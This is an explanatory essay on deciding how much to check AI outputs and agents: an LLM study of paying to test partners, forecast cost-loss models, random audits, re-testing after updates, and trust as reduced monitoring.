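AI agents increasingly make these choices themselves, for example when one agent hands work to another and can pay to test it first. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) reported how seven language models handled 324 such situations, each involving three decisions in a row. The instructions stated every cost and probability, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly.

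In 74 of the situations, a model worked with two partners and could pay to test either of them before one might be replaced. Testing was worth the fee in 42 situations but not in the other 32. The seven models therefore had 224 chances to buy a test that wasn't worth the fee, and they bought 108. In 61 of those cases, even a free test would have been useless, because no result could have improved the later decisions. The models also skipped the test in 21 of the 294 cases where it was worth buying.

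In one example, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced later expected costs by only 0.046. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice in all 74 situations. It got all three decisions right in 96.9% of the full set, compared with 56.5% for the weakest model, so the task is within reach of current AI.

Some models also overlooked less costly ways to learn. In one situation, a model could reserve routes from two advisers at an expected cost of 1.837, or use one adviser's route for 1.860. Reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked, whereas using one shows whether that adviser is any good, which lowers the expected cost of all three decisions from 9.28 to 8.68. Chu and Huang found 15 situations in which accepting a slightly higher initial cost was worthwhile for this reason. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in all 15, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5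 in none. Yet Sonnet bought an explicit audit every time in seven related situations where an audit was the best choice.

Giving the models the exact probability that each partner was reliable fixed some errors and introduced others. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously gotten right. This suggests that the models struggle partly with working out what a test is for, not only with judging how reliable a partner is. Each model attempted each situation once, and real work rarely comes with stated probabilities, so the exact rates won't carry over. A company that lets an agent decide when to test should still check how it decides, because an agent that tests often may look careful while wasting money.

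### Why learning from experience falls short

Many organisations skip formal trials and let people find out for themselves when an AI system is worth using. Millner (2009), in *What is the true value of forecasts?*, studied this kind of learning in the cost-loss model of weather forecasts. Calculations with this model usually assume that users know exactly how good the forecasts are, but Millner modelled users who learn by reinforcement, repeating choices that have worked well and dropping those that haven't.

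These users got less value from the same forecasts. Millner found the largest shortfall among users with intermediate cost-loss ratios, and for forecasts of intermediate skill. This is probably because users soon notice when a forecast is excellent or useless, but with a middling one, good and bad choices have similar results for a long time. The finding comes from a model, not from observed users, but many AI systems have intermediate skill.

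Learning this way is especially costly when a bad experience makes people stop using an AI system. Suppose each right output gains the user $10, each wrong one loses $50, and 90% of outputs are right. The user gains $4 per use on average, or $4,000 over 1,000 tasks. Someone who gives up after the first error will use the system about ten times and gain only $40 on average. They will also never discover that they were too pessimistic, because they have stopped collecting evidence. Someone who hasn't yet seen a rare, expensive failure is too optimistic, but will eventually find out by continuing to use the system.

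A short run of results can mislead even someone who keeps careful accounts. *Exploring constraints on the realised value of a forecast-based climate service* (2019) points out that a service's actual performance can differ greatly from its expected performance, so users need to consider how long they will use it. With the same AI system, the chance of having lost money overall is about 13% after 20 uses and well under 1% after 200. A manager who reviews the system after 20 uses would therefore drop it about one time in eight because of bad luck.

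Experience also changes how people respond to warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adapts the cost-loss model to include users who comply less when they have seen many false alarms. The same could happen with flags on doubtful AI outputs. Suppose a cautious setting flags 95% of errors but raises so many false alarms that staff act on only half the flags, and so catch 47.5% of errors. A setting with fewer false alarms that flags only 80% of errors would catch 72% if staff acted on 90% of the flags. An organisation that chose between them from test data alone would wrongly pick the cautious setting, because the test data would not show how often staff act on flags.

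### Spot checks after adoption

Once a company accepts outputs unchecked, it no longer sees most errors, which is the problem of selective labels again. Checking a small random sample still provides some evidence of them. The sample has to be random because checking only doubtful outputs can't show how often the confident ones are wrong.

Suppose the company that answers customers' emails with AI has an error rate of 1%. Each week it audits 20 replies chosen at random, and it stops to investigate if it finds two or more errors. At a 1% error rate, this will happen by chance in about 1.7% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the audit has a 61% chance each week of triggering an investigation. At that rate, with 1,000 emails a week, the company would be losing $11,000 a week, so even an audit that costs $5 per reply, or $100 a week, is cheap by comparison.

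A team can measure an error rate without checking more outputs as volume grows, but it has to check more to keep stopping the same share of errors. Srivastava gives an invented example in which an AI system handles refunds, 1% of its actions are unsafe, and each unsafe action that gets through costs $200. Reviewers can check 600 actions a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. In a pilot with 300 actions a day, they review everything, and the expected loss is about $33,000 a year. At 1,644 actions a day, they review only about a third and catch 31% of unsafe actions overall, so the expected loss rises to about $828,000 a year.

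The company in the example will accept losses of up to $300,000 a year. The pilot would have stayed within that limit with no reviewers at all, so its success is no evidence that the reviewers can cope with more work. To stay within the limit at the higher volume, the company would need 1,451 reviews a day. Otherwise, it should handle no more than about 920 actions a day.

A company also has to decide early what records to keep. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that data on failures and on how much people used a system may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start.

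### Measuring again after a change

Changes to a system weaken old evidence about it but don't always make it worthless. Chu and Huang give an example of an agent that is either good, succeeding 90% of the time, or weak, succeeding 30% of the time. The initial chance that it is good is 70%, which rises to 87.5% after one success. Failure on the next job of the same kind would cost 12, and a guaranteed backup costs 3.5. Delegating the job has an expected loss of 2.1, so the backup isn't worth buying.

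Suppose a software update arrives first, with a 40% chance of replacing the agent with a new one that is equally likely to be good or weak. The chance that the agent is good falls to 72.5%, and the expected loss from delegating rises to 3.18, which is still slightly better than using the backup. If the update were certain to replace the agent, the expected loss would be 4.8 and the backup would be better. The earlier success justifies delegating only while the chance of replacement is below about 52%.

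A customer seldom knows that chance, and suppliers don't always announce updates. The customer can keep a fixed set of past cases with known answers and run them after every announced update, and also at regular intervals in case of unannounced ones. Doing a full measurement only when this short test shows a difference keeps costs down. But because of the 3/n bound, a short test can't show that the error rate is very low, so high-stakes uses need a longer one.

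Changes in how people use a system matter as much as changes in the model. Under Srivastava's framework, evidence from a closely supervised system never counts as evidence for one with more freedom or less supervision. An agent that makes few harmful refunds when a person approves each one might make many more without that approval. The framework also stops counting tests of safeguards after 180 days. That limit is a prototype setting that isn't based on data, so a company whose model changes every month should choose a shorter period.

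### Trust as reliance with less monitoring

Checking something less as evidence builds up is close to what people ordinarily mean by coming to trust it. Philosophers have often defined trust as reliance plus something else, such as a belief in the other party's goodwill, and some conclude that nobody can really trust a machine. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) treats trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees. On this account, people trust an AI system more when they monitor it less or expect to gain more from it, other things equal. The gain they expect depends on how confident they are that the system will succeed.

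Ferrario's example is a lung specialist, Bob, who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Bob and his colleagues are equally good at telling when to follow it, but Bob also studies the technical documents, asks for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He gets the same results as they do with much more effort, so he relies on the system with less trust. On this account, someone who distrusts a system but has to use it relies on it with very little trust.

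Monitoring a system at first can justify monitoring it less later. Bob's interface initially takes time to use, but he may learn from it which X-rays the system reads well and then check those less. Ferrario adds that reliance should result from what the system can do. This condition is essential because low monitoring alone is weak evidence that reliance is justified. A reviewer may monitor the system little because they have studied its record for a year, or because they are overworked and approve everything unread.

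Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has systematically tested this way of measuring trust, and that some philosophers will still insist that trust requires goodwill or moral commitment. The account is useful for setting a reliance policy because a company can observe monitoring directly, by counting checks and the time they take, and compare its trend with the evidence. Months of good results would give the company a reason to cut checks from 100 a week to 20. It would lack that reason if checks fell because staff were busy, or stayed at 20 after the supplier replaced the model.
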